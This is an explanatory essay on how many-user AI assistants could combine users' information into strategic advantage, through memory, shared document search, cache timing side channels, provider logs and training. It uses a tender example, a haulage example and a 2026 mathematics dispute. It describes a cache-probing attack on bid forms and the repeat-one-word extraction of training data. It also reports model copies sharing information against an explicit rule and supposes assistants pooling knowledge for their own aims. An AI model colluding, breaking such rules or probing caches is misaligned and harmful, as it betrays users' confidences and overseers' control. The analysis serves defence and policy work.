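# Preventing many-user AI assistants from turning their users' combined knowledge into strategic advantage

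## What an assistant could learn by combining its users

A many-user assistant is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that serves many separate people and organisations at once. The same assistant may help two rival builders price the same tender, advise both sides in a divorce, and answer the health questions of millions of people. Someone who could read across all of these conversations would know much more than any single user. They could use that knowledge to gain strategic advantage, meaning a better position in bargaining, trade, competition or politics that comes from knowing what others don't. Preventing this is partly a matter of computer security, and the designers of classified government systems worked on a closely related problem for decades. It is also a matter of law and ethics, where the question is which uses of their words people could fairly object to.

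The provider of an assistant such as ChatGPT, meaning the company that trains the model or runs the assistant, operates many copies of it. An instance is one running copy, working in one session or on one task. Its context is what it can read while it works: the user's messages, any attached files, the provider's standing instructions and, in some products, notes from the same user's earlier sessions. Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. But an instance drafting one firm's bid cannot read another session unless something carries the text across, as logs, stored memories and training on conversations can. A cross-user flow is any movement of information from one user's sessions to another user, to the provider or into the weights.

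Designers have mostly built assistants with a single user in mind. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that began with one owner and came to involve other people. They point out that standard chat formats put all human input under one "user" role. They also distinguish the people who operate an assistant from "non-users", whose information enters it when somebody else types it in or a microphone picks it up. For example, a supplier that uploads its cost sheet may also be uploading the prices of subcontractors who never agreed to share them.

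The largest assistants now serve a sizeable share of humanity. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Alphabet's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so the gap between the two assistants is wider than it looks. OpenAI's models also reach more than two million businesses, according to a company statement that CTV News carried earlier in the year. Use is also concentrated. Rijo cites Comscore estimates that ChatGPT received 50% of US prompts to seven assistants in June 2026 and Gemini 30%, though Comscore disclosed neither panel sizes nor margins of error. On those shares, two of these prompts picked at random would go to the same assistant at least a third of the time.

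Much of what these users type is sensitive. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the examples of a patient anxious about a cardiology appointment and a manager who wants help negotiating a company's loan. It cites a study of 300 tools in which over 4% of prompts and 20% of files contained confidential information. An assistant can readily combine such material, even within one account. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison had ChatGPT print its stored summary of him, much of which Schneier reproduced in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*. The summary covered Willison's home town, his hobbies, the databases he worked with, the months in which each topic had come up and the share of his recent messages that counted as "bad interaction quality", although he did most of his work with a different assistant. ChatGPT had combined only his own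 sessions, for his convenience, so the summary isn't evidence that information flows between users, but it does suggest that combining information now takes little effort.

### Who could hold the advantage

Four parties could benefit from users' combined knowledge: the provider, a favoured customer, a state with access to the provider's systems, and the AI system itself, acting for its own ends. Different writers have raised each possibility, and the strength of their evidence varies widely.

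Most of the commercial worry concerns the provider. An article in Lawfare describes "replacement through knowledge acquisition", in which an AI company extracts a business customer's expertise from its prompts, files and outputs, then competes with it in the customer's own market. The US Federal Trade Commission argues that the constant demand for data at companies that sell access to models can conflict with their duty to protect it, and can lead them to appropriate a firm's "competitively significant data". Providers already have some of the means to do this. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, found that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default and reserves the right to have people read them.

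The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, expects the incentive to grow once models keep learning from the work they do. The provider with the best model would attract the hardest and most useful work, learn most from it and pull further ahead. Patel also expects businesses to see this coming and resist. Their resistance is a real check on the provider, but a weaker one if it means giving up a model that improves with every session. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) considers the same tendency across the whole economy. It argues that if a few operators control a disproportionate share of the value of all information, the people and firms that produce information lose their reason to do so, and AI systems may end up less capable as a result.

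A provider might also pass the advantage on to a customer that pays for it, owns part of the company or has found a way to extract it. A precedent from before chatbots is RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice reached a settlement with the company over the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), the theory behind the case was that access to shared data enables firms to coordinate. Patel predicts a subtler form of favour, in which providers may withhold their best models from any business that refuses to let them train on its sessions. Businesses that refused would then have a worse tool than competitors who benefit from what other customers shared.

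States can use their jurisdiction to obtain information from an assistant. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, describes a "panopticon effect", in which a state with authority over the central nodes of a global network can gather information from whatever flows through them. An assistant with a billion users is such a node. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, illustrates the centralisation of power with a hypothetical case in which the three largest AI companies hold a critical mass of data and sell it to a government for surveillance. More ordinarily, courts in many countries can order the release of particular conversations, and *When your AI knows you better than anyone* points to ample precedent in e-mail and cloud storage. Such an order reveals only one person's secrets, so a state would need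 standing access to the whole store to learn what the users jointly know.

The remaining possibility is that the assistant's copies pool what they learn and use it for aims that nobody gave them. The idea of pooling predates current products. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) observed that thousands of identical digital agents can study different data and share the results by averaging the changes to their weights, which people cannot do with their brains. Hinton was explaining why chatbots know much more than any one person. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel applied the idea to the workplace, describing billions of AIs on a server "which can copy and merge all their learnings".

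Copies of an assistant might act together even without communicating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems and notes that a common cause can coordinate their decisions as well as communication can. For example, two agents built on the same chatbot may each reason that the other will choose as they do. There is also some experimental evidence of coordination through communication. *More than Independent* (2026) found that copies of language models in a controlled game shared information against an explicit rule, and did so more often as the number of copies grew. This doesn't establish that an assistant in ordinary use has aims of its own, but it does mean that relying on every instance to choose to keep information confidential is risky.

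### A tender and a slump

Two invented cases illustrate the mechanism. In the first, a buyer invites suppliers A and B to bid, accepts the lower bid and pays that price. Each supplier knows its own cost, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100.

Each bidder's best bid is then (100 + cost)/2. If B follows this rule, its bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 50 to 100, so a bid of *b* by A wins with probability (100 − *b*)/50. A's expected profit is its margin times that probability, (*b* − cost)(100 − *b*)/50, which is largest when *b* is halfway between A's cost and 100. The same reasoning holds for B. With costs of 40 and 80, A bids 70 and B bids 90, so A wins and the buyer pays 70.

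Now suppose the same assistant drafted both bids and tells A what B is bidding. A can bid just under 90 and still win, and the buyer pays almost 20 more. B is no worse off, since it would have lost anyway. The whole loss falls on the buyer, who may never have used the assistant.

The rival can also lose. If B's cost is 30, it bids 65 and would win if A didn't know its bid. Knowing it, A bids slightly less and wins, so the contract goes to the firm with the higher cost. Averaged over all the costs B might have, with A's cost still at 40, A's expected profit rises from 18 to 35, B's falls from 16 to zero, and the average price rises from 66 to 75. These figures assume that B suspects nothing. A supplier that did would bid differently or switch to another assistant.

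A shared assistant could also spoil the tender without a leak, through collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) raises the question of whether rival firms' decisions can be independent if both delegate them to the same AI agent. It cites evidence that current models readily collude even when each has separate instructions to maximise its own firm's profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* is more sceptical, arguing that such coordination requires the agents to be alike in several respects at once, which they seldom are in practice. Firms with different data and vendors may be less prone to it, but that is less reassuring for two suppliers that have chosen the same vendor.

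In the other case, the assistant combines questions that contain no secrets of the usual kind. Suppose a country has 40 haulage firms, and in one month 30 of them ask an assistant whether to delay buying new trucks. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they reveal a slump in freight before it shows up in any statistics.

Suppose 30% of hauliers would ask this question in an ordinary month and 70% would ask it before a slump, and that the initial chance of a slump is 10%. One firm's question raises that chance to about 21%, which is hardly worth acting on. If thirty firms ask and ten do not, the odds of a slump are multiplied by about 23 million. This calculation treats the firms as independent, which is not quite right, since a rise in interest rates could lead all of them to ask the same question in a good year. Even after a large correction for this, the count would be valuable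 to whoever holds it. Without knowing any haulier's name, a truck maker could cut production early, an investor could sell the truck maker's shares, and a retailer could delay signing its freight contract until rates fell. According to *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, many platforms already compile trends in the kinds of conversations people have.

### Disclosure, inference and aggregation

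When the assistant passes B's bid to A, it discloses a fact that B gave it in confidence. Inference is harder to identify because nobody passes on the protected fact itself. Suppose the buyer publishes all bids after the award. Anyone who knows the bidding rule can double B's bid of 90 and subtract 100 to get B's cost of 80, which B never told anyone. Advice can reveal a fact in the same way. An instance that has seen B's bid might suggest that A bid 89, without mentioning B. A had expected to bid 70, so it can infer from the advice that B's bid is probably just above 89.

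The hauliers' case is an example of aggregation. No firm's question is confidential, and removing any one question would not change what they reveal together. The sensitive fact appears only when the questions are combined, so a check that looks for secrets in each message will pass all of them. Researchers working on classified databases formalized this problem.

Classified systems guard against disclosure with labels and compartments. A compartment is a set of information that only named people or programs may read. A label marks data or a program with its secrecy level and compartments. In the tender, everything from A would be labelled "confidential, supplier A" and everything from B "confidential, supplier B". An instance working for A would be cleared only for A's compartment, so the system would refuse a request for B's bid, however cleverly A had worded the instruction. This is called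 mandatory access control when the system itself enforces the rules and neither users nor their programs can change them. It protects B from a favoured customer and from an instance pursuing its own goals, provided that the labels are right and there is no unintended path between the sessions. It offers B much less protection from the provider, which assigns the labels, or from a state that can compel the provider. A program cleared for every compartment could also still count the hauliers' questions across firms, even if each firm's questions were correctly labelled and kept in a separate compartment.

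## How information leaves one user's session

When a session ends, its context disappears unless the product around the model keeps some of it, as most products do. They save notes for the user's next visit, search files that several people share, reuse computation to save money, log conversations for staff and software to examine, and train new models on some of what people typed. Any of these practices can carry information from one user to another. They differ in who can use the information later and in whether anyone could prove that the transfer had happened.

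### Saved memory and shared files

With saved memory, the product writes short notes about the user, stores them under the user's account and adds them to the context of later sessions. Normally only that account can use them, but information can still pass between competing parties if one account serves both. For example, a freelance estimator who prices supplier A's bid and then supplier B's may get advice for B that draws on notes about A's margins. Saved memory is fairly easy to trace because users can usually open the list of notes and delete entries. Some products also keep a broader summary that users see only if they ask the assistant to print it, as Simon Willison did.

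A shared document store reaches more people. When a company connects its folders to the assistant, software splits each file into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software converts it the same way and adds the passages with the closest numbers to the assistant's context. The employee never opens the file and may not know it exists. If the software doesn't check whether this employee may read each passage, a question about next year's budget can retrieve the salary list. Researchers have provoked such leaks in tests of shared memory. If the company logs which passages the software fetches and for whom, the log will show afterwards what happened.

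### Caches shared between customers

Caches carry much less information, but they can carry it between strangers. A language model reads a prompt as tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. These numbers depend only on the tokens up to that point, so two prompts that open with the same text produce the same numbers for that text. Many prompts do open the same way, often with a page of standing instructions, so providers store the numbers in a "KV cache" and reuse them.

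*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how the software finds a match. It cuts the prompt into blocks of a fixed number of tokens and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each block:

*h*₀ = H(block 0), and *h*ⱼ = H(*h*ⱼ₋₁, block *j*) for every later block.

Each fingerprint includes the one before it, so a block matches only if the whole prompt up to that point matches. The fingerprint doesn't identify the customer. If supplier A sends a prompt that opens the same way as one supplier B sent a minute earlier, the server reuses the work it did for B.

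A receives none of B's text, but A can measure that the reply starts sooner because the server had less to compute. Security researchers call this a side channel, since the information escapes through the system's behaviour rather than its answers. *CachePrune* (2026), which proposes a defence, models an attacker as learning only whether the server reused stored work for each test prompt. The attacker needs only an ordinary customer's account.

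Each attempt reveals only a yes or no, but an attacker can make many attempts. Suppose the buyer in the tender issues a standard bid form, and B has just asked the assistant to check its completed copy. A has the same form and can send copies with different prices until one comes back unusually fast. If the price could take 1,000 values, A needs at most 1,000 attempts. If the form also has a delivery date in a later block, with 100 possible values, guessing both together could take 100,000 attempts. But because the server reuses partial matches, A can find the price first and then the date, which takes at most 1,100 attempts.

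This is harder in practice. A must exactly reproduce everything before the price, as well as the rest of the block that contains the price. Network delays blur the timings, and providers usually discard stored computation within minutes or hours. Each attempt also leaves its own copy in the cache, so A can't confirm a guess by repeating it. The attack therefore works much better on forms, templates and other predictable documents than on free conversation.

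But an attacker may not need to guess anything secret. If the buyer sent its form only to invited bidders, and A gets a fast reply the first time it uses the blank form, then someone else has probably just put the same form through the same assistant, and A learns that it has an active rival. *CachePrune* is designed to keep sharing the stored work for harmless text while protecting the tokens it identifies as sensitive. That could hide B's price, but a blank form contains nothing that looks sensitive, so this leak could well remain.

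Commercial services have had this weakness. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed statistical tests that detect caching from response times. They found that seven API providers, including OpenAI, shared caches across all of their users. Response times also provided evidence that OpenAI's embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching, was a "decoder-only" Transformer, which the company had not made public.

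Most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026). Fahey investigated whether a gateway can undo this separation. OpenRouter, for example, passes requests from many customers to many providers. If it uses its own credentials for every request, a provider may treat all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. Even without a gateway, separating caches by organisation may not be enough, because two teams at a law firm may represent opposing clients and still share a cache.

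The most reliable defence is to stop sharing stored computation between users, but this means repeating a lot of work. Probing is hard to detect afterwards because the stored numbers soon disappear and each test prompt looks like an ordinary request. A provider that kept its request logs could still notice a thousand nearly identical bid forms from one account.

### What the provider can see

The provider has access to conversations without a side channel because it stores them. It does this so that users can return to them and so that it can investigate abuse and fix faults. Software sorts messages by topic or flags dangerous ones, and people may read consumer chats too, as Christakis found. Some providers also run systems that summarise conversations in bulk.

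Much of the output of this analysis is labels and counts rather than text. That protects individual users, but a count is enough to reveal the hauliers' slump. Staff with permission can use the results, and so can anyone the company shares them with. The only traces of this use are the provider's internal access records, which its users can't inspect. A contract that forbids training on a customer's data doesn't necessarily forbid this analysis, since a provider can scan a conversation for abuse without training on it.

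### Training on conversations

Training spreads information further than any other route because every instance of a model uses the same weights. The provider selects conversations, filters them, removes identifying details and trains on what remains. It may train the model to predict the text, to imitate the better answers, or to favour the kinds of answer that users rated highly. Each method changes the weights slightly, but the weights contain no record of which conversation caused which change, so a user who suspects that a model has learned from their work has no such record to check.

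De-identification removes details that point to a particular person or firm, such as names, addresses and account numbers, but it can leave useful information behind. Suppose firm B types that it always bids 10% above cost on council work because its main rival, which it names, never goes below 15%. Removing both names leaves the pricing rule intact. De-identification removes even less from a research idea, since a method of proof contains no names and works equally well for the next person who uses it. In a narrow field, the method may even identify its author, because only a few people are likely to be trying it. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a trained model, instead of removing names.

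A model can retain anything from an exact string to a general skill. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) complains that providers don't explain what it means to use data "to improve model performance". Willison asks whether a password-like key that slips into a coding session could be given to someone who later asks for a key. Willison also asks whether, if a user discusses a company's possible new directions with ChatGPT, a competitor could learn of them six months later by asking what the company might do next. Someone at OpenAI told Willison that the company calls the leak of a key "regurgitation" and works hard to prevent it, but wouldn't describe how.

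Models can regurgitate their training data. In 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini made ChatGPT output thousands of passages of its training data, including people's contact details, by telling it to repeat one word forever. Carlini and others had earlier found that larger models memorise more, and that a model is more likely to recite a passage that appeared many times in its training data. A confidential chat will usually appear only once, so the risk is lower, but a model could still recite it.

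Such tests look for copied text, so they would miss an idea that a model had picked up. A model that has learned to try a certain construction on a certain equation will express it in new words each time, and an observer will see only that the model is capable. Similarly, Willison's competitor might get a shrewd guess about the company's plans and be unable to tell whether it came from the user's chats or from the business press.

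Deleting a chat doesn't undo training on it. Training moves the weights in many small steps. If *w*ₜ stands for the weights before step *t*, *x*ₜ for the text used in that step and *g* for the direction in which the model's error on that text rises, then

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* · *g*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ),

where *η* sets the size of the step. Deleting *x*ₜ from storage leaves *w*ₜ₊₁ exactly as it was. The provider can't simply reverse the step later either, because every step since then started from weights that the deleted text had already changed. The reliable remedy is to go back to a copy of the model from before the step and train again without the text, which is very expensive for a large model. Deletion helps if it comes before the provider copies the chat into a training set. Neely (2026), in *AI training data*, a consultant's short commentary, advises professionals to treat any chat that contains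 client work or unreleased strategy as a permanent record. That is sensible advice for anyone who doesn't know when the next training run will start.

### Consumer and business terms

Whether a conversation can enter training depends mostly on the kind of account. OpenAI's rules, as summarised in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), allow the company to train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out. Content from its business products and API is excluded by default.

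Anthropic and Google also treat personal and business accounts differently. Under terms introduced in autumn 2025, Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions from personal accounts if the user leaves the training setting on, and may keep that data for up to five years. If the setting is off, it normally keeps deleted chats for about 30 days. These terms don't cover its commercial customers. Google uses consumer Gemini chats to improve its models unless the user changes a setting, but promises Workspace business customers that it won't train on their content without permission. Google also said in 2025 that it kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

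The protection these terms give depends on which account the information is in, and people can easily move information between accounts. If an employee of B pastes the firm's cost sheet into a personal account to finish a job at home, the consumer terms apply, even though B pays for a business plan. The subcontractors whose prices appear on that sheet have no setting to control how their prices are used.

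### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 two mathematicians asked whether OpenAI had trained on their unpublished work and then beaten them to a famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. Proving version A or B of the official problem would show that flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that they can blow up under a smooth outside force. The Euler equations describe the same motion without viscosity, a fluid's internal friction.

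Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems. They were extending a strategy, developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in which a carefully designed force drives the fluid to blow up. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, heavily, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, they reached their main result, blowup for the Euler equations under a smooth force, on 15 August.

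OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what came next. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. It had been training a new internal model since 28 August, with striking results, and decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. It gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents, which are instances of the model that can run code and work for long periods. Nearly 100 agents solved an Euler problem, this time one without any outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to combine the groups' best ideas. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents proved that a fluid can blow up under a smooth force.

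OpenAI contacted the pair the next day, believing that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too. In the talks that followed, Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes his account of the reply: "I was told the model did not look up user data." He asked again about training and, he says, got no answer. The pair then rushed out their results, and OpenAI published its proof on 8 September.

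OpenAI said in its announcement that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem", and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It also said that, while unlikely, it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Both statements can be true, because a model might have learned something from the drafts during training, with the names removed, even if nobody looked them up.

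The following evening OpenAI went further, telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that the company also added this to its announcement. Two months goes back to early July, so the statement covers the August breakthrough, the most valuable part of the work, but not the earlier sessions, which make up most of the project. It also refers only to Buckmaster's prompts, whereas the first admission concerned both men's use of OpenAI's products.

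Buckmaster is suspicious because of the method and the timing. He says very few people were pursuing blowup through a smooth force, so the word "forced" in OpenAI's description of its result was "a bright red flag". OpenAI also began its work after word of the pair's progress had spread. But versions C and D of the official problem include a force, and OpenAI says it set agents to work on every version. A company with thousands of agents doesn't have to choose one promising route, as a human team does.

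The method was also public. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the idea without the pair's drafts. Similarities between OpenAI's work and the pair's are therefore weak evidence of copying. OpenAI also says that the proofs differ significantly, and its agents' Euler result needs no outside force, while the pair's does.

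The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports further assurances from OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. Brown also acknowledged that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on released products and not during evaluations. These assurances mostly concern direct access during the project rather than what earlier training had already put into the weights.

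No evidence shows that OpenAI used the drafts, either directly or in training. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether it did and isn't accusing anyone. The two sides also dispute who deserved credit and what they said to each other privately, but neither dispute is relevant to where the model's ideas came from.

Another mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, raised a similar complaint that week. He had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT before an OpenAI model, Astra, built the first known "non-sofic" group, which algebraists had long sought. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Thom asked OpenAI whether his chats had entered its training data and whether the system could reach them while it worked. An OpenAI researcher replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom now thinks the reply answered only the second question. He had switched training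 off on 29 June, but that setting doesn't cover earlier chats. Like Buckmaster, he was surprised that the model had chosen his own less popular approach, but he doesn't claim to have proof that it used his chats.

Even on OpenAI's account, some information passed from the pair to the company, because the rumour that prompted its effort was about them. The rumour contained no mathematics and was partly wrong, but it suggested that a solution was within reach. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Live Science, warned that such rumours can now trigger a huge AI effort before the original researchers finish, and that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions as a result. This rumour travelled between people, but a provider could learn much the same thing from its own logs by noticing that several specialists had suddenly begun to check long proofs about one equation.

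Records that could largely settle the dispute may well exist, and OpenAI would hold most of them. The Next Web lists three things to establish: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. The plan matters most at first, because a business account would normally have kept the drafts out of training. Live Science could not establish whether Buckmaster had a business or a personal account. The history of his training setting would also matter, as would Alpöge's account type and setting history.

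If the terms did allow training, somebody would have to search the training data for passages that match the drafts. This would work even if names had been removed, because the search could look for the mathematics. It would have to cover more than one model, because OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of the internal model during the project, and Codex, which combined the groups' ideas, may have run on another. Finding no match would be strong evidence in OpenAI's favor. A match would show that the drafts had entered training, but not that they had made any difference to the proof.

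The agents' prompts and messages could help answer that remaining question by showing when a group first tried the strategy behind the proof, and whether it had just read a paper by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how the company's work began, which would also need access to the training data.

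## Norms for information given to an assistant, and how well models keep them

Whether information has been wrongly passed between users depends on where it was supposed to go, and people usually have definite views about that. A patient expects a doctor to describe a symptom to a specialist but not to an employer. A bidder expects the buyer, but not rival bidders, to see its price. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy, contextual integrity, on such expectations. According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of the theory, it may now be the leading account of privacy among legal scholars and computer scientists who work on policy. Researchers also use it to test whether AI models can keep information confidential, and the models have so far done poorly.

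### The five parameters, applied to a tender

Under contextual integrity, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" or "required by law"). Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy. A tenant who tells a landlord their income has lost no privacy, because landlords normally ask for it.

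In the tender, supplier B types its price of 90 into an assistant to check its bid. B is both the subject and the sender, the recipient is the instance working for B, the information type is an unopened bid, and the transmission principle is that B shares the price in confidence to prepare the bid. When B submits the bid, the buyer becomes the recipient, which is also proper. If an instance passes the price to supplier A before the deadline, the subject and information type are the same, but the flow breaks the norms of tendering because the recipient is a rival and the price is no longer held in confidence. A rule that doesn't specify the recipient, such as "bid prices are secret", would also forbid B from submitting its bid to the buyer.

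Nissenbaum favors existing norms by default, but accepts that a new practice can displace them if it better serves the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. The purposes matter most in the tender. A buyer invites bids so that suppliers will compete on price, and when A learned of B's bid of 90, the whole loss fell on the buyer. If only B's consent mattered, that loss wouldn't count, and it would be acceptable for A and B to agree to show each other their bids, which would defeat the purpose of the tender.

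The theory fits this case imperfectly, because Nissenbaum wrote about personal information and B is a company. Its five parameters still apply, but privacy may not carry the same moral weight for a company. A is also an opponent, and *Loyal Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that protect a client's interests, argues that contextual norms don't capture a recipient who probes for information to exploit. For example, A could ask a shared assistant whether 75 is a safe bid, then 80, then 85. Each question is an ordinary request for advice, but if the answers draw on B's price, together they will reveal it. Knowing that A is a rival is enough to rule out handing over the price, but the assistant must also work out what A could infer from its answers.

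### When no single flow looks wrong

In the haulage case, each haulier asks whether to delay buying trucks, and is both the subject and the sender of that information. The provider's system receives it, on terms that let the provider analyse conversations to run and improve its service. Thirty such flows seem as proper as one, but anyone who counts them learns that a slump is coming. A possible objection to contextual integrity is therefore that a theory that judges flows one at a time can approve every step towards a harmful result.

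Nissenbaum anticipated much of this. She argues that ten people glimpsing a shopper's cart on ten different occasions is not the same for privacy as one party recording it every time, because the same information reaches a different recipient. Similarly, a truck dealer who hears one customer hesitate is in a different position from a provider that hears thirty.

In her fuller answer, Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which analysts derive "higher-order" data from "lower-order" data. In the 1980s, US officials matched lists of welfare recipients against the federal payroll to find people who were on both. Later the retailer Target used purchases to work out which of its customers were pregnant. Nissenbaum rejects the common assumption among companies that if they may hold the purchases, they may hold whatever they can infer from them. She argues that a pregnancy is a different type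 of information from a purchase, with its own norms, which apply however the company found out. She adds that these norms may also apply to the lower-order data, so that a shop should treat sales of vitamins with more care once it knows what they reveal.

On this view, the forecast of a slump is a new type of information about the 40 hauliers as a group, and somebody has to decide who may properly receive it. Few hauliers would object if a trade association collected the same figures from its members and published them for everyone, but most would object if the provider sold the count to one truck maker. The theory can therefore explain what is wrong with the sale, as long as somebody notices that the inference is possible.

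Applying the norm to individual questions is harder. Suppose the first three hauliers whose sessions an analyst reads all ask about delaying. With the probabilities assumed earlier, the analyst's estimate of the chance of a slump rises to 21%, then 38%, then 59%. If a rule barred anyone outside the trade from holding a better-than-even forecast, reading the third question would break it, even if that question matched the first word for word. A system that enforced such a rule would have to track what each recipient already knew.

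*Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) extends contextual integrity in this direction. Before information *a* goes to a recipient *v*, the system checks whether the transfer is proper given *D*(*v*), the record of everything *v* has received so far. It then runs the same check for every later recipient that the planned work would pass *a* to, and approves the flow only if all of these transfers are proper. The test set had 144 cases, each with four agents, and an attacker controlled one or two of them. The method cut unauthorised disclosures by 86% to 94% relative to a check that already used each recipient's history, so the gain came from checking later recipients. It kept at least 94% of the accuracy on the task. In the cases that involve combinations of information, the test set lists which combinations are sensitive, but no such list exists for questions about trucks.

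Some information also has no recognisable type. Nissenbaum concedes that raw data such as mouse clicks and location coordinates fall outside privacy norms altogether, because they appear to mean nothing until someone analyses them. Assistants generate plenty of such data, such as response times that reveal a shared cache and the small changes to a model's weights after training on B's chats.

A provider that already holds the hauliers' questions can count them without any new flow of information. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for how a recipient uses information. By 2019 she was increasingly persuaded, because one company can acquire another's data by buying that company. The argument is at least as strong for an assistant's provider, which receives the information legitimately and could misuse it without passing it to anyone.

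AI agents have led experts to debate again whether the theory needs revision. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026. Some favored abandoning the theory because agents work in many settings at once and settled norms for them don't yet exist. Others thought its basic idea was sound but that people would have to apply it differently.

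The discussion was more favourable at a June symposium on contextual integrity, where Nissenbaum was on the opening panel. According to *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026), participants worried that the word "agent" hides whose interests the software serves, and saw mapping information flows as a way to find out. But Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University described a weakness he called "context gaming", in which companies shape what users expect until a doubtful flow looks normal. He proposed combining the theory with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only what it needs for a stated purpose.

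Context gaming may be the more serious problem for assistants. Missing norms can develop over time, but providers are well placed to influence how they develop, since they write the terms and choose the default settings. If providers train on consumer chats by default for some years, users may well come to expect it, and their expectation would then be poor evidence that the practice is fair. Data minimisation would still provide a useful test in the haulage case, which is whether the provider needs to count questions by industry to run an assistant.

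### What AI companies ask of their models

AI companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes handling entrusted information responsibly. Claude should not harm third parties on a client's behalf, and it should refuse to help a business collect its users' data illegally. Anthropic also allows for conversations with several users, some of whom may have authority that others lack. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and not to reveal confidential instructions given by the companies that build on them.

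These rules mostly concern what an instance can read in its own conversation, which is understandable because it normally can't see anyone else's. But neither document has a specific rule for facts a model learned in training from another customer's chats, or for requests to count what customers across an industry are asking. OpenAI's privacy rule is about people, so it may not cover a company's bid. Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power in extreme and illegitimate ways, such as by rigging an election, but this probably wouldn't cover a well-timed sale of a truck maker's shares.

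Google organised a workshop on contextual integrity at CPDP, a privacy conference, in May 2026. The programme entry, *Contextual Integrity for AI Agents*, presents the theory as both a way to teach agents about norms and a benchmark for testing them. The workshop shows that Google is interested in the theory, but it isn't a commitment about how Google's models will behave.

All of these texts guide a model's conduct, but they don't limit what the provider's staff may do with the logs, which is a matter for contracts and the law. Professional rules, such as those for law firms with opposing clients, are much more specific about who may know what.

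### How models perform when a team shares them

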